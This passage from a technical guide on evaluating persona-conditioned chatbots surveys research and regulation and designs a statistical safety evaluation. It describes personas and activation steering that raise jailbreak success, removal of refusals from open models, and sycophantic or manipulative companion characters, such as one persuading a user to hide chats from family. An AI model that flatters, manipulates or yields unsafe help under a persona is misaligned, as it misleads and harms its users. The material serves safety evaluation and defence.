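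Popular characters were less safe than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. A plain average over characters therefore probably understates what users encounter. An evaluator could weight each character by its number of chats:

exposure-weighted rate = Σ(chats × unsafe rate) ÷ Σ(chats)

All of these rates come from single questions in fresh chats. Other testers have held longer conversations. Adult researchers for the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action (2025), for example, spent 50 hours talking to Character.AI's chatbots. Longer conversations can reveal harm that builds up gradually, but they are harder to repeat exactly on 16 platforms.

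### Which characters gave unsafe answers

To compare characters across platforms, Wei and colleagues subtracted each platform's unsafe rate from the unsafe rate of each of its characters. A language model labelled the characters' features from their public profiles, and the team checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 96% of them. The table gives the average difference in percentage points.

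| Feature | Less safe than the platform average | Safer than the platform average |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | Cruel, vain or corrupt: about +13 | Humble, optimistic or diplomatic: about −10 |
| Relationship to the user | Enemy: +8.2; paramour: +7.2 | Acquaintance: −4.7; friend: −4.2 |
| Feelings about the user | Dislike: +5.0 | Like: −1.9 |
| Build | Overweight: +4.8; tall: +3.0 | Weak: −8.3 |

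Characters who were villains, sex workers, members of criminal groups or creators of adult content had rates more than 15 points above their platform's average. Race made almost no difference, and male, female and non-binary characters had similar rates.

These are correlations between features that often occur together. Child characters were nearly 10 points safer than average, for example, but they are also never allowed to produce adult content, and characters with that restriction tended to be safer anyway. A strong character may be less safe because users who write strong characters tend to make them violent. An evaluator could test this by changing one feature of a character and keeping the rest of its description the same.

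The character also accounts for much less of the variation in unsafe answers than the platform does. A humble character on a typical platform would still give unsafe answers to about 55% of the questions, three times the rate of the general-purpose models, so removing villainous characters would not prevent most of the unsafe answers.

Wei and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the less safe characters from their features, and it reached an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). They left out characters whose rates of unsafe responses were between the average and one standard deviation above it, so a platform would have to classify harder cases than the test included. For nine of the 16 harm categories, the best F1 score was below 0.67. A platform could use the classifier to choose which characters to test first, but it would still need to test the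 rest.

### Characters that agree too readily

A friendly character can pass a safety test that uses harmful requests and still mislead its user through flattery. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises parents, reports that in its own testing Character.AI lacked the social understanding to encourage users or disagree with them at the right times.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) measured this kind of sycophancy in 13 open models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. Each model played 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and rated each persona's agreeableness on a 40-item questionnaire. The persona then responded to 4,950 messages in which a user stated an opinion and asked for agreement. Agreement scored 1, partial agreement 0.5 and disagreement 0.

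In nine of the models, more agreeable personas agreed with the user more often. But in all nine, the average persona agreed less often than the same model without a persona. The table shows three of these models and two exceptions.

| Model | Agreement, no persona | Average agreement, with persona | Correlation with agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
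| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.37 | 0.59 | −0.20 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.39 | 0.40 | −0.48 |

Agreeableness therefore predicts which of a model's personas will flatter most, but not whether a persona flatters more than the plain assistant. The abstract also overstates the effect, reporting standardised differences between high- and low-agreeableness personas of up to 2.33, while the largest in the paper's tables is 1.28.

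Three of the four models without a positive correlation rated all the personas as about equally agreeable, so the questionnaire may not have captured the differences between the personas. The fourth, GPT-OSS 20B, rated the personas differently, but its rate of agreement hardly changed from one persona to another.

Shah and colleagues also propose a "trait-truthfulness gap":

gap = (agreement with persona − agreement without persona) × (1 + agreeableness)

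They interpret negative values as a sign of greater truthfulness. If two personas each agree 0.3 less often than the baseline, the formula gives −0.3 for a persona with agreeableness 0 and −0.6 for one with agreeableness 1, so the more agreeable persona looks more truthful for the same behaviour. The messages also express opinions, many of which have no correct answer, and a persona that contradicts everyone isn't being truthful. A better test would have two users state opposite opinions to the same persona and count how often it agrees with both.

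These results complicate the earlier finding that Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer unsafe answers when prompted with a highly agreeable personality than with any other single-trait persona. On the same model, agreeable personas are also the most likely to endorse whatever the user believes. An evaluator who chose characters only by their responses to harmful requests could therefore favour sycophantic ones.

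### Villains that models play badly

Safety training may also make models worse at fiction. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had 18 versions of leading models play 800 characters from novels, with 200 at each of four moral levels. Another language model listed where each portrayal departed from the character's traits and rated each lapse from 1 to 5. The score was:

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1D_m + 0.15T

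Here D is the sum of the lapses, D_m is the worst one, and T is the number of turns the character spoke.

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the decline came between flawed heroes and egoists, so selfishness was enough to make a character harder to play. Among villains, the hardest traits to portray were hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to charm her way into a rival's tower. GLM-4.6, which played villains best, wrote a tense battle of wits, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and threats. A toxicity classifier might rate the second version as more harmful, even though its villains were much worse at deception.

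The size of the decline is somewhat uncertain because the scoring formula gives a bonus for extra turns of dialogue. The 0.59 gap between paragons and villains is about the same as the bonus for four extra turns, so it could change if villains spoke less often than heroes.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, noting that Claude models rank lower for villains than for general chat. But Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 scored even lower, and the team did not measure any model's safety. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests this explanation more directly by comparing a model before and after the alignment stage that follows instruction training.

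| Average role-play score | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly moral characters | 19.70 | 25.42 |
| Mostly immoral characters | 15.37 | 17.79 |
| Gap | 4.33 | 7.63 |

The paper reports the first gap as 4.53, but its scores give 4.33. Immoral characters already scored worse before alignment, which suggests that alignment widens the gap rather than creating it. After alignment, their overall score rose slightly and they seem to have become more engaging in a story, but the part of the score that measures faithfulness to the character fell from 13.44 to 7.01.

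### Depicting harm and enabling it

A model that convincingly plays a villain who lies and threatens isn't necessarily dangerous, and one that plays the part badly may still give a user working instructions for fraud. Yi and colleagues measured only how faithful the portrayals were. Wei and colleagues counted both toxic language and criminal advice as unsafe, although they accept that users may expect toxic language from a villain. Evaluators need to score toxic language separately from criminal advice.

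Chat adds a complication that novels don't have, because the user is often a character in the story. A con artist on a character platform could produce any of the following:

| Output | Effect outside the story |
|---|---|
| Lies skilfully to another character | Usually none |
| Explains a workable fraud step by step | A reader could carry it out |
| Persuades the user to hide the chats from their family | The user is cut off from help |

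A character's output can depict harm, enable it, or harm the user directly. To detect output that enables fraud, an evaluator could remove the names and plot from the answer and ask a judge whether the rest would help someone commit it. To detect direct harm to the user, a judge must read the whole conversation and consider the user's situation, since a sentence that is harmless in one story may be manipulative when a lonely user takes it seriously. A separate score for fidelity to the character would then show whether a safety measure removes the dangerous help or only makes the villain less convincing.

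### What the rules require of a persona

China's Interim Measures, in force since July 15, 2026, cover services that simulate human personality traits, thought patterns and communication styles for ongoing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures require safety assessments and extra protection for minors and elderly users. Article 13 also requires providers to identify risks to users promptly, as Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* explains. Simulating a personality therefore brings a service under the rules, but this does not in itself require the provider to test each personality. In the Chinese law article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) propose adding a mechanism for testing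 risks in advance.

California's first companion law took effect on January 1, 2026. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) reports that it requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI, have protocols for suicide and self-harm, and report annually from 2027. In September 2026, the governor signed a second law that adds risk assessments before release and independent audits for services that admit children. Most of its duties begin in July 2027, according to Mondaq's *Adam's Law*.

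New York's law, signed on October 28, 2026, restricts what a persona may do. From January 2027, a chatbot talking to a minor may not flatter the user, claim a personal or professional relationship, or present itself as an authority figure, according to The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). It also may not use personal information the minor shared more than 12 hours earlier. A persona that plays a minor's girlfriend would clearly break these rules, and one that plays a minor's teacher might too.

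Compliance will be difficult to test because the law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy, as The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* points out. The restrictions also apply at any point in a conversation, so an evaluator needs to count the conversations that contain any violation, not just the average number of violations per reply. The judge in *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test for AI companions, similarly labels a whole dialogue unsafe if any reply is unsafe, even if later replies are safe.

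Bans, disclosures and annual reports don't test assigned personas. China's safety assessments and California's risk assessments come closer, but on a platform with hundreds of thousands of characters, either would show little unless the assessor tested a sample of them. Developers may also test personas voluntarily. An early company document, *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023), describes a content-safeguarding pipeline for a service where users build personas from keywords such as "bubbly". The legal duties don't show whether developers now report persona tests in the system cards they publish with new models.

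## Designing a complete evaluation

An evaluation of a persona-conditioned model involves a series of choices, and the early ones limit the later ones. A workable order is:

1. Name the product and everyone who can alter the persona.
2. Choose the conditioning routes that those people can use.
3. Choose the personas, including benign ones, and a baseline.
4. Check that each persona took hold on each route.
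5. Choose harmful and harmless requests.
6. Choose the turns, tools and memories.
7. Validate the judges.
8. Write down the decision rule, then run the tests.

This section uses the example of an invented company that offers a homework tutor and several companion characters, all based on one 8-billion-parameter model, which it runs on its own servers. It sets each personality with a system prompt, adds example dialogues for some, and plans to steer the model's activations so that the personalities last through long conversations.

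### Which routes to test

If a service is closed and never steers its model, evaluators would do better to put their effort into more prompts, longer conversations or better judging than into steering tests. Ordinary users of such a service can't reach the model's activations, so a steering test would measure a state that no user will encounter.

The objection fails when the provider itself steers the model, because every user then talks to the steered version. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, an automatic attacker that saw only the model's text succeeded more often after the developer had steered the model for a harmless purpose. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also steer it themselves.

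| Deployment | Who can change the persona | Routes to test |
|---|---|---|
| Closed service that uses prompts | The company, and users through their messages, saved memories or characters they write | System prompt and example dialogues, plus training if the company trains personas |
| Provider that steers its own model | The same people, but every user gets the steered model | The same routes, plus steering with the product's own vectors and strengths |
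| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | All four routes, with several steering strengths |

A provider that steers a model's activations to produce a persona should test the exact vectors, layers and strengths in its product, with the usual system prompt in place, because users will encounter them together. Controls such as random vectors help the provider find out whether unsafe answers come from the persona or from the disturbance that steering itself causes. These controls matter less for the decision to release, since an unsafe answer does the same harm either way.

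A persona test can't show that an open-weight model is safe from someone who wants harmful answers, because that person can disable refusals without using a persona. Arditi and colleagues did this to 13 open models by removing one direction from each model's activations. Persona tests can still reveal harm that a well-meaning developer might cause by accident, such as steering a model toward conscientiousness and getting one that answers most harmful requests. Because the publisher can't recall released weights, it should also test ways of setting a persona that it doesn't use itself.

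Some services fall between these types. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model through a website keeps the weights private but needs to test trained personas. Before a closed service adopts steering, it needs steering results from its own model. Li and colleagues recommend checking steering separately on each model because prompt results didn't predict steering results.

The example company uses system prompts, example dialogues and steering, so it tests three routes.

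### Choosing the personas

The company chooses twelve personas. Six are the personalities it will offer. Two are rewordings of the most popular of these, because rewording alone can change the attack success rate (ASR) by more than ten percentage points. Two are unpleasant characters that users are likely to create, one is unusually cautious, and one is neutral. The neutral persona has a description as long as the others but no marked traits. A random vector of typical length replaces it under steering. The baseline is the same model with no persona.

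Most of these personas are benign, but they need testing as much as the villainous ones. In *Persona Non Grata*, the most dangerous steered persona on Llama-3.1-8B was conscientious and agreeable. Ordinary job descriptions can also affect safety. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 15 role prompts of the kind users share with each other in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. A fixed jailbreak succeeded 14% of the time without a role. Depending on the role, adding one lowered that rate by as much as 10 percentage points or raised it by as much as 50.

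### Checking that the persona took hold

A low ASR means little if the model never adopted the persona. Evaluators usually check this with a personality questionnaire, but a model can score well on individual traits without having the intended personality. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on essays by people whose Big Five traits were known, then tested each model on all 32 combinations of high and low traits.

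Training reduced the variability of the questionnaire answers by roughly 15% to 33%. But no model reproduced the full profile for more than 3 of the 32 combinations, and guessing would get one right on average. Scores on individual traits were close to those in earlier studies, which had reported success.

If a model has an independent 80% chance of getting each of five traits right, it gets all five right only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). An evaluator should therefore report how often the model gets the whole profile right, especially for a persona with several pronounced traits.

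Essays are an unusual way to install a persona, so these results don't show that system prompts fail equally often. Rajput and colleagues also relied on the questionnaire alone, and nobody read the models' writing. A better check uses everyday requests, such as planning a birthday party, and has a judge rate the replies on every intended trait and people rate a sample of them. The example company can use the same 50 everyday requests on all three routes, which also lets it check whether the steered tutor is about as patient as the prompted one.

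If a method fails to induce a persona, the company should record the result as "persona absent". If it counted the result as a pass, a steering vector could pass just by being too weak to have any effect.

### Harmful and harmless requests

The company uses 380 harmful requests in eight domains, about as many as Li and colleagues used. It also uses the 250 harmless requests from XSTest. A real product would also need requests specific to its users. For a homework tutor, these might cover cheating in exams, dieting and meeting strangers.

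The harmful requests shouldn't all be so blatant that the model always refuses them. Park and colleagues gave seven open models a system prompt for each Big Five trait, and no harmful request succeeded when they sent it plainly, with or without a persona. When they added jailbreaks they had prepared against the model without a persona, at least one persona raised the ASR in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and jailbreak.

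An evaluation that uses only plain requests misses how personas change a model's vulnerability to jailbreaks. For Llama-2-7B, the conscientious persona raised one jailbreak's success rate from 2% to 58% and another's by 4 percentage points, but did not raise a third's. On Llama-3.1-8B, one persona reduced a jailbreak's success rate from 54% to 2%.

The test set needs some borderline requests that the baseline occasionally answers, and at least one fixed jailbreak applied to every persona. A fixed jailbreak probably understates the risk from a determined attacker, who could adapt it to the persona.

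Even the zero success rate for plain requests depends on the test conditions. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vicuna-7B, with no jailbreak, gave successful answers to 24% of what appear to be the same 50 requests. Park and colleagues also tested Vicuna-7B, but they always took the model's most probable next token, whereas Nguyen and colleagues sampled at a common default setting. The two teams also used different judges. Evaluators should use the sampling settings that the product's users will get.

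### Turns, tools and memories

Refusals can strengthen or weaken during a conversation, so the company needs to test at least one early and one late turn. It can use its own records to choose the late turn, for example the number of turns that one conversation in ten exceeds. The baseline has to receive the same user messages, or the comparison would mix the effect of the persona with that of the conversation. The company should also switch on any reminders that the product gives the model.

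If the tutor can search the web or send messages, the company also needs test tasks that involve using tools, and a judge that reads the tutor's actions as well as its text. If the tutor remembers pupils, the company needs to test it with realistic memories, with irrelevant memories of the same length, and with no memories. The report should give the results of these tests in separate rows because they use different tasks and measures, and an average that combined a leaked file with an insulting sentence would have no clear meaning.

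### Judges and the decision rule

Correcting an ASR for the judge's errors requires human labels from each cell, meaning each combination of persona and route. With 200 answers per cell and two people labeling each answer, the company's 36 cells would need 14,400 labels. That is more than the number of harmful-request responses in the whole first-turn test, and people are slower and more expensive than models. The company could instead label only the baseline, every cell whose result is close to its limit, and a few cells chosen at random. It should also set this plan in advance.

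The definition of success can greatly change a jailbreak's measured success rate. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, translation-based jailbreaks succeeded 96.0% of the time when success meant an answer without refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the answers had only translated the request back into English. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two such rates can't be compared because they measure different things. The company must therefore use the same definition, judge and version of the judge's instructions for every persona and the baseline.

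It also has to decide what result would stop a release before it sees any results. Otherwise, it will be tempted to set the limit just above the ASR of its most popular character. The example company adopts these rules for each cell:

- The rise in ASR over the baseline must be below 5 percentage points, even at the upper end of its 95% interval.
- ASR itself must be below 10% at the upper end of its interval.
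- False refusals must rise by less than 10 points, again at the upper end.
- One confirmed answer that would help someone kill many people stops the release.
- An untested cell has no approval.

The limit on ASR itself is necessary because otherwise a model that was already unsafe could pass with any persona that made it no worse. No study provides a correct value for these limits, but the company can base them on the number of harmful requests it expects. If it receives 10,000 a month, a rise of 5 percentage points in ASR means about 500 more unsafe answers, and the company has to decide whether it would accept that.

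A rule about the upper end of an interval also prevents a persona from passing just because the test was too small. A small test often finds no significant difference between a persona and the baseline because it has too little data to detect one. Under the company's rule, a small test gives a wide interval, so the persona fails. Statisticians call this kind of rule a non-inferiority test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the related equivalence test, in which the whole interval must lie between lower and upper limits fixed in advance.

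The same paper includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The company can do this by running the baseline again and treating the second run as a thirteenth persona. If the second run fails the rule, something is wrong with the test. The company can also test a persona already known to be dangerous, which should fail the rule.

### What 380 requests can show

Twelve personas, three routes and 380 harmful requests give 13,680 responses, and also testing a late turn doubles this to 27,360. The 250 harmless requests add 9,000 responses per turn, and the baseline adds 630. Generating that many responses is manageable for a model of this size, but the precision of each result depends on the 380 requests in its cell.

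If p is the measured ASR and n the number of requests, the simple 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 380 requests, this gives about ±2.0 points at an ASR of 4% and ±4.6 points at 30%. The formula works poorly for rare events. If no answer is unsafe, it gives an interval of zero width, as though the model could never fail. In that case, an exact calculation gives an upper limit on the ASR of about 1% for 380 requests and about 6 or 7% for 50, the number in a typical domain. Finding no unsafe answers in one domain is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe there.

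Many published evaluations omit this step. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reported intervals may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that typical pipelines understate standard errors by 40% to 60%. If that applied here, the ±2.0 points at 4% would widen to between ±3.3 and ±5 points.

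### Comparing a persona with the baseline

Every persona receives the same requests as the baseline, so the company can compare each persona's answers with the baseline's, request by request. For example, the baseline might give 15 unsafe answers out of 380 (3.9%) and a persona might give 27 (7.1%).

| | Persona safe | Persona unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline safe | 351 | 14 |
| Baseline unsafe | 2 | 13 |

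Treating the two results as separate samples gives a rise of 3.2 points with an interval of ±3.2, which just includes zero. But 13 of the unsafe answers come from requests that both versions got wrong, and these reveal nothing about the persona. Only the 16 requests where the outcomes differ matter. If b is the number that became unsafe and c the number that became safe, then:

rise = (b − c) / n

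standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With b = 14 and c = 2, the interval shrinks to ±2.0 points, so the rise is between 1.1 and 5.2 points. The persona is clearly less safe than the baseline and narrowly fails the company's rule. The paired comparison needed no extra responses, only a record of the outcome for each request. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing paired differences and their standard errors.

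Answers that share a request aren't independent, and ignoring this makes intervals too narrow. If the company draws five answers to each of the 380 requests, it has 1,900 answers but still only 380 requests. The increase in uncertainty depends on how similar the outcomes for one request are:

variance inflation = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per request, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same request. If ρ is 0.8, the variance is 4.2 times what the simple formula assumes for 1,900 answers. At an ASR of 4%, the correct interval is ±1.8 points, only slightly narrower than the ±2.0 from a single answer per request. Using 1,900 different requests would give ±0.9. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, standard errors that account for repeated answers can be over three times as large as the simple ones.

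The same problem affects averages over personas. The 13,680 responses all come from the same 380 requests, so the average ASR is much less certain than it would be with 13,680 independent responses. The company can account for this by resampling whole requests. It draws 380 requests at random with replacement, keeps every persona's answer to each one, recalculates the average, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these averages is the 95% confidence interval. The company should also keep paraphrases of the same request together when resampling.

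### When the same request gets different answers

Repeated answers to the same request add little precision to the average, but they can reveal requests that only sometimes get unsafe answers. If a persona gives an unsafe answer to a request one time in twenty, the chance of seeing only safe answers is 86% with three attempts and 8% with fifty.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested four models on about 225 risky prompts, first with three answers to each and then with 20 to 100. In the short test, 81.7% of model-prompt pairs had no failures. With more answers, some of those pairs failed intermittently, and models with similar scores in the short test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilized after 20 to 50 answers.

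Short tests underestimate the number of prompts that can fail, but not the average failure rate. Broadwater's conclusion that they systematically underestimate risk is therefore true only if risk means the number of prompts that can fail. If the answers are independent, the expected failure rate is the same with one answer per prompt as with a hundred, though one answer gives a very noisy estimate for any single prompt. Broadwater also counts incoherent answers as failures, so the rates aren't the same as attack success rates.

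Nguyen and colleagues give a more extreme example. None of 50 plainly worded harmful requests succeeded when Llama-2-7B answered each one once. When it answered each one 100 times, half of the requests drew at least one answer that the language-model judge counted as successful. This matters for real products because users can press a "regenerate" button.

Looking for a single bad answer among many also multiplies the judge's mistakes:

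chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − f)^K

A judge with a false-positive rate of only 0.7% would wrongly flag half of all requests after 100 attempts at each, even if the model never failed. Nguyen and colleagues inspected the answers themselves and informally estimated the true figure at about 42%. A person should check any answer that decides whether a request counts as a failure.

The baseline needs the same number of attempts as the persona. In the same study, one jailbreak scored 32 points higher than another under the original settings but 50 points lower after the team changed the number and arrangement of attempts. An unequal number of attempts could also reverse the ranking of two personas.

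Drawing 50 answers to every request in all 36 cells would take 684,000 responses. The company could reduce this to 10,000 by choosing 50 requests, including some that the baseline refuses and some with serious consequences, and drawing 50 answers to each request from the baseline and from each of the three most worrying cells. It should then report both the share of answers that are unsafe and the share of requests that get at least one unsafe answer.

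### The worst of 36 results

A release decision often depends on the worst persona, but the worst measured result is partly due to chance. Suppose all 36 cells have a true ASR of 4% and each measurement has a standard error of about one point. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 36 results will be around 6% on average. An evaluator who published that figure as the persona's ASR would overstate it by about two points.

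Significance tests have the same problem. With 36 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84% even if no persona has any effect. Dividing the 5% by 36 gives a stricter cutoff of 0.14%. The persona with 14 newly unsafe requests and 2 newly safe ones has an exact p-value of 0.4%, which would be significant in a single comparison but misses the stricter cutoff.

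The company should retest the worst cells on new requests from the same domains and of similar difficulty. Rerunning the original requests isn't enough, because a persona may have scored worst only because of the particular requests used. If the model always picks its most probable token, a rerun would also return the same answers. The company should therefore set aside a second batch of requests at the start and use it only for retesting.

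A complete evaluation should use fresh requests to retest the two or three worst cells on each route where possible, because the actual worst persona may have scored better by chance in the first test. The baseline must answer the same fresh requests. If it also does worse on them, the new requests are harder and the persona did not cause the decline.

### A cheaper first pass

The company could begin with 40 requests per cell, five from each domain, which takes 1,440 responses for the first turn. It would then run the full test only on cells whose unsafe answers reach a set threshold. The table shows how often a cell would miss the full test under two such thresholds.

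| True ASR of the cell | Skipped if the threshold is 2 unsafe answers | Skipped if the threshold is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 52% | 79% |
| 10% | 8% | 22% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Both thresholds catch nearly every cell with an ASR of 20% or more. The lower one also sends about half of the ordinary cells to full testing, so it saves less work. The higher one misses more than a fifth of the cells with an ASR of 10%, even though these exceed the company's limits.

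With a threshold of 3, about eight of 36 ordinary cells would go forward to full testing by chance. If the company adds four of the skipped cells at random, the first pass and the full tests take 5,520 responses, or 40% of the original 13,680. The random four are worth testing because they show what the first pass misses. If one of them is dangerous, the company should test the remaining skipped cells in full. For cells that went forward because of their unsafe answers, it should calculate the final ASR from only the other 340 requests, since the first 40 will exaggerate it.

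The first pass is especially likely to miss failures confined to one domain. Suppose a persona gives unsafe answers to a fifth of the requests about self-harm and none elsewhere. If the first pass includes only five self-harm requests, the persona has about a 6% chance of reaching the threshold of 3 unsafe answers. A company that worries about one domain should include more requests from that domain from the start.

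An evaluation should not save work by skipping one of the ways of conditioning a persona, because a first pass that used only system prompts would probably have dropped the conscientious and agreeable persona on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Reporting the results

The company can summarise its results by route and turn and list all the cells in an appendix. In the invented results below, the baseline has an ASR of 3.9% and refuses 5% of harmless requests at both turns. The worst persona is the one with the highest ASR in the main test. The interval is for the increase in that persona's ASR over the baseline, measured on 380 fresh requests.

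| Route and turn | Average ASR | Worst persona | Its ASR on fresh requests | Rise in points (95% interval) | Highest false refusal | Personas untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, turn 1 | 6% | Cruel rival, 14% | 11.1% | 4.2 to 10.0 | 9% | 0 |
| Example dialogues, turn 1 | 4% | Cruel rival, 6% | 4.7% | −0.8 to 2.3 | 21% | 0 |
| Steering, turn 1 | 12% | Patient tutor, 34% | 31.1% | 22.5 to 31.7 | 6% | 0 |
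| System prompt, turn 20 | 5% | Exam coach, 9% | 5.5% | −0.3 to 3.5 | 8% | 4 |
| Example dialogues, turn 20 | – | – | – | – | – | 12 |
| Steering, turn 20 | – | – | – | – | – | 12 |

The averages alone would have hidden the main problem. Steering has an average ASR of 12%, but with it the patient tutor, the company's main product, gives unsafe answers to almost a third of the fresh requests. The cruel rival fails the rule under a system prompt. With example dialogues, every persona meets the ASR limits, but one fails because it refuses 21% of harmless requests.

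The worst persona's failure rate also doesn't show how many requests fail with at least one persona. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the most successful version of a jailbreak missed some prompts that other versions could exploit. The same can happen with personas. If the steered tutor fails on 34% of requests but 46% fail with at least one persona, then 12% fail only with other personas, and repairing the tutor would leave those failures in place. The company should report both figures.

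Ulurmak and Kurban recommend keeping different kinds of evidence separate instead of combining them into one safety score. For this company, a combined score could let the low false-refusal rate under steering offset the dangerous answers. The report should also record the exact versions of the model, prompts, vectors and judge, the sampling settings, and the outcome of every request. Another evaluator could then repeat the comparison when the company updates its model. The old results shouldn't count as approval for the new version.

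The empty rows matter as much as the failures. The company wanted steering to make its characters last through long conversations, but it hasn't tested any steered persona at turn 20. Under its own rule, it can't release steering for that purpose, even if it fixes the tutor and every first-turn result passes.
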